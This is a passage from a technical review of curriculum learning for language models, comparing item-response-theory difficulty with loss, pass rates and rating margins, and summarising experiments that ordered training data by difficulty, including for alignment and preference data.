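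Replacing $b \le \theta$ with $P \ge 0.5$ selects the right items for the current trainee but can make training unstable. A lookalike with $a = -2$ and $b = 0.5$ has a pass probability of 0.73 at $\theta = 0$, so it is in the training set. As the trainee learns to refuse harmful requests and reaches $\theta = 1$, the probability falls to 0.27 and the lookalike drops out, just when the trainee begins to need such counterexamples. The remaining data then push the trainee towards still more refusal, which removes more lookalikes.

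Li, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Competence-aware Curriculum for Visual Concepts Learning via Question Answering*, track a separate ability for each thing the model has to learn, and this offers a repair. Their data are questions about computer-generated pictures of simple objects, such as "what color is the rubber ball in front of the metal cube?". Each concept $c$, such as red or left of, has a difficulty $b_c$, and the trainee has a competence $\theta_c$ for it. The chance of answering question $j$ is a product over the concepts it contains:

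$$P_j = \prod_c \sigma(\theta_c - b_c)^{q_{jc}},$$

where $q_{jc}$ counts how often concept $c$ occurs in the question. (The full model adds a term for lucky guesses, which they leave out when selecting questions.) If a question needs three concepts and the trainee handles them with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, it answers correctly with probability 0.41. Because the terms multiply, strength in one concept can't make up for ignorance of another.

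At each stage, the method re-estimates all competences and difficulties from the trainee's accumulated answers. It then trains on the questions whose pass probability lies between a lower and an upper bound, and adds the new answers to the record. Earlier stages of the trainee serve as the crowd of respondents. Training converged in about 400,000 iterations, compared with 800,000 for a hand-designed curriculum and 1.2 million for no curriculum, and used fewer than 300,000 of roughly 700,000 questions.

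Li and colleagues give their bounds on a log scale. If these are natural logarithms, the most accurate setting kept questions with pass probabilities between 0.007 and 0.47. The trainee learned best from questions it would more often than not get wrong, which the rule $b \le \theta$ excludes. Raising the lower bound to about 0.05, with no upper bound, left accuracy at 70% after 770,000 iterations, whereas most other settings had reached 98% or 99% by then. Waiting until questions were easier kept the trainee from ever learning some of what it needed. Requiring a pass probability of one half may therefore be far too strict, at least for questions built from many parts.

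For alignment data, refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones and telling the truth could each be treated as a separate competence. Lookalikes would then have positive slopes on their own scale. If the trainee became stricter and less likely to pass them, they would move into the selected band instead of out of it, reversing the instability described above. The main obstacle is labelling, because someone would have to decide which values each alignment example involves, whereas Li and colleagues' system extracts the concepts from the wording of each question.

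*FADE* (Duncun, Ellison and colleagues, 2026) avoids labels by taking 32 "skills" from a text encoder's representation of the prompts. Its authors model the pass probability as $\sigma(z_i \cdot \theta_t - b_i)$, where $z_i$ is how strongly prompt $i$ depends on each skill and $\theta_t$ is the trainee's current ability on each. After every batch, they update $\theta_t$ quickly and $b_i$ slowly, because they expect the trainee to change much faster than the relative difficulty of two similar prompts. A change in $\theta_t$ immediately changes the predicted pass probability for related prompts that the trainee hasn't attempted. Duncun and colleagues report better accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for the same number of generated answers. For safety prompts, the encoder may again miss the one word that makes a request harmful.

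### Fixed and adaptive schedules

An adaptive rule can re-rank items as the trainee's ability changes. If the trainee in the opening example improves from $\theta = 0$ to 1.5, item D goes from last to first in reward variance and from third to first in information. A fixed order is set without knowing when that will happen. But direct comparisons of the two approaches are mixed. With IRT difficulties and the language model BERT, Lalor and Yu's fixed root schedule had higher average accuracy than their adaptive rule on four of six tasks, while the adaptive rule did better in PUDF's later experiments.

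In reinforcement learning, Koyluoglu's method adapts without tracking each prompt. It sorts prompts into nine bins by how many of eight attempts the untrained model got right, and keeps a running estimate of each bin's current reward spread and the uncertainty in that estimate. To fill each place in a batch, it draws a plausible value for every bin and takes a random prompt from the bin with the highest draw. The estimates for unused bins become more uncertain, so the method eventually tries those bins again. It has to pool prompts because the average prompt came up at most 0.21 times in a 250-step run, too rarely to estimate each prompt separately. Bins based on crowd difficulty could serve the same purpose if they predicted the results of the model being trained well enough.

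The adaptive method raised accuracy from 37.5% before training to 42.9%, compared with 41.6% for random prompts. Selecting prompts once, before training, captured between half and two thirds of the advantage over random prompts. So a good fixed selection helps, at least for mathematics, but adjusting it as the model learns helps more. One reason is that prompts the model always fails at first can become solvable. Koyluoglu cites a study of search agents in which about 20% of the queries went from the same result on every attempt to mixed results during training.

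Even a rule that tracks reward variance can detect this late, because it has no signal until the first pass. Some older methods instead score learning progress, the rate at which performance on a task is changing in either direction, so they bring back tasks that the trainee has begun to forget. This is useful for alignment data because a trainee that becomes stricter may lose its ability to answer harmless requests it once handled well.

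Adaptive rules require more work on alignment data than on mathematics. Re-estimating $\theta$ from 1,000 prompts means generating 1,000 responses and having a judge score them each time, although preference pairs need only log-probabilities. PUDF re-estimates $\theta$ once per epoch, which would give it almost no chance to adjust in an alignment run of one or two epochs, so a builder would have to update the estimate every few hundred steps. And because the order depends on the model being trained, two runs with different random seeds will use the data in different sequences, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the order.

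## How IRT difficulty differs from loss, pass rate and hand-made measures

An easy-first order needs only one number per example, and the training model's own loss, ratings supplied with the data, or a word count can provide it with less work than having a hundred models answer everything. These scores measure difficulty for different models or people, so two scores for the same example can differ without either being wrong. The pass rate, which is the share of models in a group that pass an item, is also simple to compute, and it gives the same order as the Rasch model whenever every model in the group has answered every item.

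### Scores from the trainee

The most direct measure is the trainee's current loss. For a prompt $x_i$ with target answer $y_i$, the loss at training step $t$ is

$$\ell_i(t) = -\log \pi_t(y_i\mid x_i),$$

often divided by the number of tokens in the answer. Kumar, Packer and Koller, in *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models*, turned this kind of score into a curriculum in 2010. Their method repeatedly picks the examples that are easy for the current model, updates the model on them, and loosens the definition of "easy" until all the data are in use. In the simplest version, the trainee uses example $i$ if $\ell_i(t) < \lambda_t$, where the threshold $\lambda_t$ rises during training.

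Training dynamics replace this snapshot with statistics from a whole training run. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, define an example's confidence $c_i$ and variability $v_i$ over $E$ epochs as

$$c_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\pi_e(y_i\mid x_i), \qquad v_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\big(\pi_e(y_i\mid x_i)-c_i\big)^2},$$

where $\pi_e$ is the model after epoch $e$. If the probability of the correct label goes 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, the example has confidence 0.58 and variability 0.26. An example stuck at 0.1 has confidence 0.1 and variability 0. Swayamdipta and colleagues call the stuck kind "hard-to-learn" and found that many such examples had wrong labels. They call examples with high variability "ambiguous". But neither formula depends on the order of the epochs, so an example that the model learns steadily can get the same variability as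 one that it keeps learning and forgetting.

These scores also come from a finished run, so a builder has to train once before ordering the data for a second run. On a commonsense dataset, scores from runs with different random seeds correlated at 0.75 or higher on average. At 0.75, scores from a single run are fairly noisy, but the mean of five runs would have a reliability of about 0.94 by the usual formula for averaging noisy measurements.

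The trainee's pass rate on a prompt is $k/G$, where $k$ is the number of its $G$ attempts that pass. With eight attempts this is a coarse measure, because a prompt with a true pass probability of 0.5 will give between two and six passes 93% of the time. But pass rate measures behaviour more directly than loss does. A trainee that already refuses a request with "I can't help with that" may still have a high loss on a target refusal written in another style. Sorting alignment data by loss may therefore partly sort it by how closely each answer's style matches the trainee's own.

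### Scores from teachers, raters and word counts

Teacher-based curricula first fine-tune a stronger model on the training data, then typically define an example's difficulty as one minus the probability that this teacher gives to the correct answer. The scores therefore depend on the teacher. *Confusion-Aware Transfer Teacher Curriculum Learning Framework* (2026) contrasts two image classifiers. The first makes scattered mistakes, and the paper treats its difficulty scores as noise. The second mixes up classes that look alike, such as calling cats dogs, and its scores reflect real ambiguity. A teacher can also memorise wrong labels during fine-tuning, which makes mislabelled examples look easy.

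Surface measures, which need no model, include the number of words in the prompt, the rarity of those words, the number of reasoning steps in a worked solution, and the school grade a question was written for. Grade level reflects difficulty for people. Length is only a guess at difficulty, and it is unclear whether it approximates difficulty for people or for models.

For preference pairs, the usual hand-made score is the rating margin. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* defines it as

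$$M = s_w - s_l,$$

where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the ratings of the better and worse responses, and treats a larger $M$ as an easier pair. The ratings often come from a language model that graded the responses when the dataset was built, so the margin costs nothing extra. The reward margin has the same form but uses the scores of a separate reward model. Both measure how clear the choice was to the rater, which may say little about how hard the pair is for the trainee.

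### Counting passes gives the Rasch order

Suppose every model in the crowd has answered every item. Let $r_m$ be the number of items that model $m$ passes and $s_j$ the number of models that pass item $j$. Under the Rasch model, the log-likelihood of the whole response matrix is

$$\log L = \sum_m r_m\theta_m - \sum_j s_j b_j - \sum_m\sum_j \log\big(1+e^{\theta_m-b_j}\big).$$

The responses to item $j$ enter only through the count $s_j$. It makes no difference which models passed. Setting the derivative with respect to $b_j$ to zero gives

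$$s_j = \sum_m \sigma(\theta_m - b_j).$$

The right-hand side is the same decreasing function of $b$ for every item. An item that more models pass therefore gets a lower difficulty, and items with equal pass counts get equal difficulties. For six models with abilities from −2.5 to 2.5, spaced one unit apart, any item with three passes has $b = 0$ and any item with four has $b = -1.12$.

The result also holds for marginal maximum likelihood and when all items share the same prior. If item 1 had more passes than item 2 but also a higher difficulty, swapping the two difficulties would raise $-\sum_j s_jb_j$ and leave the rest of the likelihood unchanged, so the original values could not have been the best fit.

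With complete data, the Rasch model ranks items in the same order as average accuracy, which undercuts a common argument for IRT. Kordi and colleagues object that average accuracy considers one question at a time, whereas IRT estimates difficulty and ability jointly. *A Psychology-based Unified Dynamic Framework for Curriculum Learning* similarly argues that a question isn't necessarily easy just because a good student answers it. Both statements are true, but both papers use the Rasch model, so joint estimation can change the order only if responses are missing.

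It also limits how finely a small crowd can rank a dataset. With $M$ models, an item can have only $M+1$ possible counts of correct answers. PUDF's crowd of ten pretrained models, each fine-tuned for three different lengths, would give 30 test-takers and 31 possible counts for as many as 353,000 training examples. PUDF reports five different difficulties for its five hardest film-review snippets (0.263, 0.190, 0.181, 0.175 and 0.164). One more failure among 30 models should change a difficulty by more than 0.1, so these gaps probably come from randomness in the fitting procedure. A builder would do better to treat such items as tied and break the ties with another measure, such as the trainee's loss.

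Kordi and colleagues had a much larger crowd, because they took existing results from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They calibrated each dataset separately:

| Dataset | Subject | Questions | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | 1,170 | 5,611 |
| BBH | Mixed reasoning | 5,250 | 4,354 |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic | 1,319 | 5,870 |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic subjects | 12,032 | 4,359 |
| MATH (hardest level) | Competition mathematics | 1,324 | 4,437 |
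| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 756 | 4,433 |

Refitting the Rasch model to a random 25%, 50% or 75% of the models gave question orders that correlated with the original at 0.998 or above. This is unsurprising, because even a quarter of the models is more than a thousand, and pass rates from that many randomly chosen models should match those from the full set. A random subset also has the same mix of model families, so the test can't show whether the order would suit training a different kind of model. A better check used two Qwen3 models from outside the set, whose accuracy fell from the easier questions to the harder ones, although earlier Qwen models were on the leaderboard.

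### When IRT does change the order

IRT and pass rates can rank items differently when some models haven't answered every item. Suppose only weak models, with $\theta = -1$, answer item X and half of them pass, while only strong models, with $\theta = 1$, answer item Y and 60% pass. Y is easier by pass rate, but X is easier by Rasch difficulty, which is −1.0 for X and 0.6 for Y. The Rasch ranking is better because it accounts for Y having been answered by stronger models.

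If a builder saves money by giving each item to a random third of 100 models, IRT's correction is much smaller. The average ability of the models that answer an item varies with a standard deviation of about 0.14, while the standard error of a difficulty estimated from 33 answers is nearly 0.4. IRT removes only the smaller error. The correction matters more when the missing answers are systematic, for example when newer models answered only the newer datasets.

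The other exception is the two-parameter model, which can rank items differently from their pass rates. In a crowd with normally distributed abilities, about 20% of models pass an item with $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, and about 36% pass one with $a = 0.4$ and $b = 1.5$. Sorting by $b$ puts the first item earlier even though fewer models pass it. For a trainee of average ability, pass rate is the better guide, because such a trainee has a 5% chance of passing the first item and a 35% chance of passing the second.

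Models with more parameters can also introduce errors that a count cannot. Kordi and colleagues tried fits with up to four parameters per item, where the fourth was a ceiling on the pass probability. The four-parameter fit placed questions that no model could answer near the middle of the difficulty scale, apparently because a low ceiling explained the failures as well as a high difficulty did. Fits with a guessing parameter gave some easy questions a high difficulty by attributing the correct answers to luck. Kordi and colleagues therefore went back to the Rasch model.

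Even when other measures rank items in the same order, IRT has the advantage of putting item difficulty and model ability on the same scale. A pass rate of 70% describes the group that attempted the item, not how likely the model being trained is to pass. Hand-made scores have the same weakness. When sentence length and word rarity replaced IRT difficulty in PUDF, the resulting scores didn't match the range of the model's estimated ability.

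### What discrimination adds

Take the six models above, numbered from weakest to strongest, and two items that three of them pass.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Pass rate | Rasch $b$ | Fitted slope $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Q | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.36 |

Item P separates the strong models from the weak ones. Passing item Q is almost unrelated to ability, and if anything the weaker models do slightly better. Under the Rasch model, P's pattern is about 400 times as likely as Q's, so Q fits badly, but both items still get $b = 0$. The two-parameter model also gives them the same difficulty, because both curves cross one half at $\theta = 0$. Only their slopes differ, so a builder who fits a two-parameter model and then sorts by $b$ alone ignores the difference between them.

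Six answers are weak evidence for a slope, though. Three passes can fall among six models in 20 ways, so an item unrelated to ability that three models pass would match P's pattern one time in 20. With 100 models and normally distributed abilities, the standard error of a slope near zero is about 0.2. That is small enough to distinguish an item unrelated to ability from one with $a = 1$, but not from one with $a = 0.3$.

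Inamdar and colleagues compare their transitional problems, which every model above some level passes and every weaker model fails, with the C-score, which they define as the number of models that solve a problem. P and Q both have a C-score of three, but only P is transitional. Among transitional problems, the C-score would give the same levels as their method. Their curriculum beat one sorted by C-score in their experiments, so the gain must come from removing problems like Q and not from ordering the others differently. This further supports using discrimination as a filter.

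### How far models and people agree

In the datasets Kordi and colleagues studied, hand-made measures did not track a crowd's difficulties closely enough to replace the crowd. Most rank correlations between Rasch difficulty and the measures available for each dataset were between −0.3 and 0.3.

| Human measure | Dataset | Rank correlation with Rasch difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | MATH | 0.56 |
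| Reasoning steps | GSM8K | 0.49 |
| Question length | BBH | 0.42 |
| Reasoning steps | MATH | −0.08 |
| Answer length | MuSR | −0.13 |
| Answer length | MMLU-Pro | −0.28 |

The correlations' inconsistency is a bigger problem than their low values. Longer answers go with harder questions in MATH but easier ones in MMLU-Pro, so someone who sorts a new dataset by answer length can't know in advance whether the questions will run from easy to hard or from hard to easy. Some of the weak correlations may understate the agreement between measures, because the MATH questions all come from the hardest official level, which leaves little variation in human difficulty, and the school labels in MMLU-Pro distinguish only high school from college.

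Some questions' difficulty rankings don't match their grade level. A third-grade question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction of motion ranked in the hardest tenth of ARC, and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B failed it. A college question about classifying an enzyme ranked in the easiest tenth of MMLU-Pro. Wrong answer keys could explain strong models' failures on easy-looking questions, but a manual check of the hardest GSM8K questions found only five mislabelled ones, under 4% of that group.

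Surface measures of the text do no better at predicting which examples are difficult for a single model. In *Four Quadrants of Difficulty*, Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage (2026) studied 3,647 examples of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Nine linguistic measures together with perplexity (how surprising the text is to a pretrained model) explained less than 10% of the variance in any score taken from training, such as loss or confidence. Disagreement among human annotators, however, was associated with those scores. For alignment data, this suggests that annotator disagreement is a better sign of difficulty than prompt length.

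Real test results from people are only partly informative about which questions are hard for models. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, fitted a Rasch model to the answers of 21 language models and compared the difficulties with those from real students. The rank correlations were 0.13 for a medical licensing exam, about 0.30 for two sets of reading questions and 0.39 for SAT mathematics. Part of the mismatch comes from a ceiling effect, because at least 90% of the models correctly answered each of 75.6% of the 667 medical questions. Each of those roughly 500 questions had 19, 20 or 21 passes, so they share just three difficulty values and the models' answers can barely rank them. Finished chat models produce the same problem on safety items.

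Asking a language model to rate difficulty directly takes even less work. In the same study, the chance that a model rated a question it got wrong as harder than one it got right averaged 0.56, where guessing would give 0.50. GPT-5 did best at 0.67. Testing the model being trained is therefore a better way to find out which questions are hard for it than asking it to rate them.

Inamdar and colleagues report closer agreement with human ratings after filtering. The average human rating of transitional chess puzzles rose from 1525 at the lowest level to 1646 at the highest, while the average for all puzzles solved at each level stayed between 1352 and 1360. However, the comparison favours their method because a strong player solves most of the puzzles that a weak player solves, so the sets of all solved puzzles overlap heavily and their averages could hardly differ.

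### Loss or a crowd

Loss measures how difficult an example is for the trainee itself at its current stage of training. If the trainee lacks the crowd's guardrails, its loss reflects this from the first step. If it learns one kind of refusal quickly, its loss on similar examples also falls, while the IRT difficulties estimated from the crowd's responses stay fixed.

Loss and IRT would rank items in the same order if the trainee followed the crowd's response pattern. Under the Rasch model, its expected loss on an item would be $-\log\sigma(\theta - b)$, which rises with $b$. At $\theta = 0$, this is 0.13 for an item with $b = -2$ and 2.13 for one with $b = 2$. The two orders therefore differ only where the trainee departs from the crowd's pattern, and the choice between them depends on whether those departures are real. Some reflect real differences, such as missing guardrails or a gap in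 the trainee's knowledge. Others come from answer style, or from a model early in training whose probabilities are not yet very meaningful.

A more serious drawback of loss for alignment is that it can set off the same feedback loop as selecting items by $P \ge 0.5$. If the trainee already tends to refuse, refusals have low loss, so a self-paced curriculum starts with them and leaves helpful answers to harmless requests until last. According to *Self-Paced Curriculum Learning*, a predetermined curriculum ignores feedback from the learner, while a self-paced one can't use prior knowledge and is prone to overfitting. A fixed order from a crowd would not strengthen this trainee's particular bias, though it would pass on any bias the crowd shares.

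A fixed measure also makes experiments easier to interpret. Toborek and colleagues point out that when difficulty depends on the current model, a builder can't tell whether the training data became harder because the schedule added harder examples or because the scores changed. IRT difficulties stay fixed, so only the schedule can change the data.

The main options compare as follows:

| Measure | Whose difficulty | Extra cost | Follows the trainee? | Effect of a reversed label |
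|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current loss | The trainee's, now | Little | Yes | Looks hard until memorised |
| Confidence across epochs | An earlier copy's | One training run | No | Looks hard, with low variability |
| Trainee's pass rate | The trainee's, when last tested | 8 answers per item | Only if repeated | Looks hard |
| Teacher's confidence | A stronger model's | Training the teacher | No | Looks hard, or easy if memorised |
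| Rasch difficulty | The crowd's | 100 answers per item | Only through $\theta$ | Looks hard |
| Two-parameter fit | The crowd's | 100 answers per item | Only through $\theta$ | Negative slope, if allowed |
| Rating margin | The rater's | None | No | Can look easy |
| Prompt length | Unclear | None | No | None |

The compute estimates assume eight attempts by the trainee and a crowd of 100. A crowd then takes less compute than testing each trainee only if about 13 or more trainees use its difficulty estimates, assuming that every answer takes the same compute and each trainee is tested once. A builder who trains a single model would get more relevant information from testing that model.

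Wrong labels affect nearly every difficulty measure that involves a model, so an easy-first order may help partly by postponing mislabeled examples. Prompt length doesn't depend on the label, so it is a useful control. If sorting by length helps as much as sorting by loss, postponing mislabeled examples can't be the whole explanation.

### What a small margin means

The rating margin handles reversed labels worst. It is never negative, because the higher-rated response is always labeled as the better one. If a rater gives a harmful answer 8 and a good refusal 3, the pair has a margin of 5 and goes near the front of an easy-first order with its label reversed. An independent reward model can give such a pair a negative margin, which would expose the error.

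*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* reports that about half of the pairs in two popular datasets, one with 61,000 pairs and one with 7,000, have a margin below 1. In the larger dataset, 7,387 pairs have a margin below 0.5. The paper argues that small-margin pairs still contain useful information, though many developers discard them as noise.

Both views can be right about the same data. Suppose each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, and all true differences were equally likely beforehand. The chance that a pair's label is reversed is then 24% at a margin of 0.5 and 0.2% at a margin of 2. Discarding the small-margin pairs removes most of the reversed labels, but three out of four discarded pairs are correctly labelled.

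The correct ones may involve subtle distinctions, such as between two refusals when one explains its reasons slightly better. A third possibility is that people really disagree. One response to a medication question might state the maximum dose while the other recommends seeing a doctor. A rater who sees merit in both could give each a 7, and more accurate ratings would not widen that margin.

A crowd's responses contain some evidence about which case applies. If half the models rank each of these pairs correctly, the Rasch model gives all of them the same difficulty, but other patterns in the responses should differ:

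| Reason for the small margin | Slope on general ability | Slope on strictness | Same choice when the prompt is reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle but real difference | Positive | Near zero | Usually, for strong models |
| Two equally good responses | Near zero | Near zero | Often not |
| Subtle difference, reversed label | Negative | Near zero | Usually, for strong models |
| Disagreement about values | Near zero | Positive or negative | Usually |

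Discrimination on a single scale can identify subtle distinctions and reversed labels. Toss-ups and disagreements about values both have a slope near zero, so separating them requires a second trait or a test with reworded prompts. If a distinction is too subtle for every model tested, they will all be guessing, and a correct label will look like a toss-up.

The margin may also matter for a reason unrelated to label quality. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* links small-margin pairs to likelihood displacement, in which DPO lowers the probability of both responses. This can happen because the DPO loss depends only on the difference $h(y_w) - h(y_l)$, so raising the better response's log-probability by 10 and lowering the worse one's by 10 gives the same loss as lowering them by 5 and 25 respectively. The paper suggests that nearly identical responses cause displacement by producing unstable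 gradients. But similar ratings don't imply similar texts, as the medication example shows. A builder who wants to avoid displacement should probably measure the similarity of the two responses directly, since neither the rating margin nor an IRT difficulty measures it.

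## Experiments that ordered training by difficulty for a crowd of models

A difficulty measure is useful for building a curriculum only if training in its order produces a better model, or an equally good one with less compute. The experiments that test this with difficulty scores derived from other models all use capability tasks, where each item has a known right answer. They give some support for training on easy examples first, but several also changed which examples the model was trained on, so the effect of the order is hard to isolate.

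### Ability matching on language tasks

The most complete test of IRT difficulty comes from *A Psychology-based Unified Dynamic Framework for Curriculum Learning* (PUDF), which trains a model only on examples whose difficulty is at or below the model's current ability. The experiments fine-tuned three small language models on six tasks from GLUE, a collection of English classification tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive, with three runs per condition. In the baseline, each model trained on all the data in random order for up to 20 epochs, stopping early once accuracy on held-out data no longer improved.

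| Trainee | Parameters | Accuracy, random order | Accuracy, PUDF | Minutes, random order | Minutes, PUDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTaV3 | 86 million | 90.03 | 90.95 | 179 | 97 |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 82.77 | 83.74 | 230 | 124 |
| T5 | 220 million | 87.43 | 88.29 | 372 | 193 |

Accuracy rose by almost a point for each model, and training time fell by 46% to 48%. The gains varied a lot between tasks. T5 improved by 3.6 points at recognising paraphrases in news text but lost 0.6 points at judging whether a sentence answers a question. On RTE, the smallest dataset, no model improved significantly.

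Part of the time saving comes from training on less data, since on most tasks the trainee started with about half of the examples. The times also leave out calibrating the difficulties, which required a crowd of 30 fine-tuned models to answer the whole training set. If the crowd models are the trainee's size and answering takes a third of the compute of training, those 30 passes use as much compute as 10 epochs of training, and fine-tuning the crowd adds at least five more. An ability-matched run saves at most about nine epochs, so a builder would have to reuse the difficulties at least once to save any compute.

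With DeBERTaV3, the closest competitor to PUDF was a curriculum in which a second model learns which data to choose through reinforcement learning. PUDF reports an average accuracy of 90.68 for this curriculum, but the six task scores in the same table average 90.35, so PUDF's lead is probably 0.6 points rather than 0.27. A self-paced curriculum reached 90.19, and the best of four curricula based on sentence length or word rarity reached 89.72, slightly below random order.

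PUDF's developers also swapped the difficulty measure and the schedule separately. Averaging their task scores by dataset size gives a different picture from the overall average:

| Difficulty measure | Schedule | All six tasks | Four largest datasets | Two smallest datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random order | 90.03 | 92.86 | 84.37 |
| Sentence length | Linear | 89.62 | 92.94 | 82.98 |
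| Sentence length | Ability-matched | 87.85 | 91.66 | 80.21 |
| IRT | Root | 89.48 | 93.28 | 81.90 |
| IRT | Linear | 90.07 | 93.50 | 83.21 |
| IRT | Ability-matched (PUDF) | 90.95 | 93.63 | 85.57 |

Over all six tasks, most of the gain required both IRT difficulty and ability matching. IRT difficulty with a linear schedule beat random order by only 0.04 points, and ability matching raised the gain to 0.92. Sentence length with ability matching did much worse than random order, but that isn't a fair test of length because the lengths and the estimated abilities had no common scale.

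On the four largest datasets, however, the linear schedule accounted for 0.64 of the 0.78 points. The evidence for ability matching therefore comes mainly from the two small datasets, which have 2,200 and 3,300 training examples. A schedule that starts with 1% of the smaller one gives the trainee about 22 examples, less than one batch of 64, so it may have been a poor choice for so little data. The results there are also noisy. RTE has 278 test questions, and accuracy under the linear schedule varied between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points.

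PUDF includes no control run in which the trainee gets the same number of examples per epoch, chosen at random. On two of the large datasets, the trainee reached its best accuracy with 90% to 95% of the data, before the hardest examples had entered training. Some of the hardest examples are barely usable. The five hardest film-review snippets include the fragments "rooting against ," and "of the best, most", each labeled positive or negative. Deleting such examples might have worked as well as postponing them.

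### Problems that separate models sharply

Inamdar and colleagues controlled for selection by training on the same problems in several orders. They kept only transitional problems, which cleanly split a series of models into weaker ones that fail and stronger ones that pass. They compared the easy-first LevelUp order with its reverse, a random order of the same problems, and random samples of the full training set, using the same number of training steps for each. Other baselines sorted the full training set by length or by number of reasoning steps.

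For mathematics, they used GSM8K's school arithmetic problems, base models from the Qwen2.5 family, and several series of models to grade the problems.

| Series used to grade the problems | Trainee | Result for LevelUp |
|---|---|---|
| Six checkpoints of a 1.5B model, 35% to 59% accurate | 1.5B | Beat every other order and baseline |
| Checkpoints of a 0.5B model | 0.5B | Beat the other orders, matched random samples of the full data |
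| Models of increasing size, up to 32B | 0.5B | Beat the other orders |
| Models of increasing size, up to 32B | 1.5B | Beat every other order and baseline, by a smaller margin |
| A 1.5B model given up to 16 worked examples | 0.5B and 1.5B | Beat every other order and baseline |

LevelUp beat a random order of the same problems in every setting. This is the best available evidence that an easy-first order based on other models' results can help, apart from any benefit of choosing better data.

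The benefit of the filter is less consistent. With the 1.5B checkpoints, transitional problems in random order beat samples of the full training set. With the 0.5B checkpoints, they must have done worse than the full data, since LevelUp beat them and only matched the full data. The filter kept 2,092 of 6,500 problems with a series of 1.5B checkpoints, but more than 80% with a series of models of different sizes, whose accuracies ranged from 38% to over 93%.

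With a larger crowd, one could try something similar by removing items with low discrimination and sorting the rest by $b$, but nobody has shown that this works with a crowd of unrelated models. Inamdar and colleagues' series were all closely related to the model being trained.

In chess, sorting transitional problems from easy to hard improved accuracy over a random order of the same problems by 9.9% in relative terms for ordinary positions and 6.0% for puzzles. Sorting by the number of legal moves lowered accuracy by 7.3%, while sorting by human rating or solution length made little difference. An easy-first order therefore helps only if its difficulty measure reflects what is difficult for the model being trained.

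Most of these runs were short. In the 1.5B checkpoint experiment, each ordered run took about eight minutes, compared with 25 for the run that supplied the checkpoints. Grading problems this way therefore means spending more compute on producing the checkpoints than on the ordered training. When Inamdar and colleagues trained a 1.5B model for a few more steps on problems graded by larger models, LevelUp's advantage shrank. The order may therefore mostly affect how fast a model learns and have less effect on its final performance.

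To avoid testing every problem, they also used a text-embedding model to match problems from a second mathematics dataset to the GSM8K problems at each level, which gave 539 problems out of about 5,000. Training on these from the lowest level to the highest beat the other orders and random samples of the second dataset. This is encouraging for the approach of calibrating a sample of training data and estimating the difficulty of the rest.

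### Training on one tenth of the difficulty range

Kordi and colleagues used a far larger crowd, but trained on one level of difficulty at a time. They sorted each of six datasets by Rasch difficulty and cut it into ten equal parts. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of a model on one part for five epochs and tested it on the other nine. They repeated this with seven Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, and compared each result with the same model's accuracy before fine-tuning.

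The gains were largest on parts close in difficulty to the training data and shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, sometimes becoming losses. When Qwen2.5 14B trained on the easiest tenth of MMLU-Pro, a set of academic questions, it did well on neighbouring easy parts, but its results worsened quickly from about the middle of the difficulty range upwards. On BBH, a mixed reasoning test, training on the hardest questions made the model worse at the easiest ones. On GSM8K, the Qwen models improved moderately across difficulty levels, while the Llama models mostly did not.

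School science questions from ARC produced almost no change at any distance, perhaps partly because there was so little training. A tenth of ARC is 117 questions, which gives about 73 updates over five epochs, compared with about 750 for MMLU-Pro. Small test sets also add noise, since a score of 50% on 117 questions has a standard error of 4.6 points.

These results count against training only on easy data and hoping the skill carries over to hard cases. But they don't test a curriculum, which goes on to harder data. Whether a curriculum helps depends on how well a model learns from the second tenth after training on the first, which Kordi and colleagues didn't measure because they started every run from the same model. They also didn't train on a random tenth of the data, so we can't tell whether a mixture of difficulties would have avoided the losses.

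If learning carries over best between neighbouring levels, a curriculum should probably raise the difficulty gradually. A single easy-first pass ends with a long run of hard examples, which on data like BBH could undo some of what the model learned from the easy ones. Keeping easy examples in the mix, as Bengio and colleagues' original definition of a curriculum requires, can help prevent this.

### Null results and the effect of selection

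Other curricula have often failed to improve the final model, and Inamdar and colleagues cite two examples. *When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2020) found no benefit over random order when the data were clean and the model could train to convergence. Its curriculum based on other models' success rates helped only when data were noisy or limited. This is probably the most relevant null result for IRT, because success rates and Rasch difficulties give the same order when every model has answered every item. In a 2024 study by Mannelli, Ivashynka and colleagues, curricula brought no benefit to networks with many more parameters than the task required.

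Limited data doesn't guarantee that a curriculum will help, either. In the 2023 BabyLM challenge, teams pretrained language models on only 10 to 100 million tokens, and a variety of curricula failed to beat the baseline. None of these curricula adjusted difficulty to the model during training.

The positive results above fit this record fairly well. PUDF postponed fragments and examples with doubtful labels, and Inamdar and colleagues trained for a short time. Neither result shows that ordering data by a crowd's difficulty estimates would improve a model trained for a long time on clean data.

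*Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) tested how much of a curriculum's benefit comes from selecting data rather than ordering it, though in pretraining and with surface measures such as text length. It took three curricula under which the model's performance peaked early and then declined, kept only the data used before the peak, and retrained on that data in random order. This beat training on the full dataset in random order, which suggests a filtering effect, but training on the kept data in curriculum order did better still. The comparison somewhat favours the ordered runs, because the cut-off was the point at which they had performed best.

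Whether easy-first or hard-first order works better may also depend on the model being trained. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) compared the two orders on mathematics, holding the data, training budget and optimisation fixed. Stronger models benefited from easy-first order on simpler tasks, while hard-first order often worked better for weaker models or on harder tasks. Difficulties estimated from a crowd of models would rank the items the same way in both cases, so a builder would still have to find out whether to start with the easy items or the hard ones.

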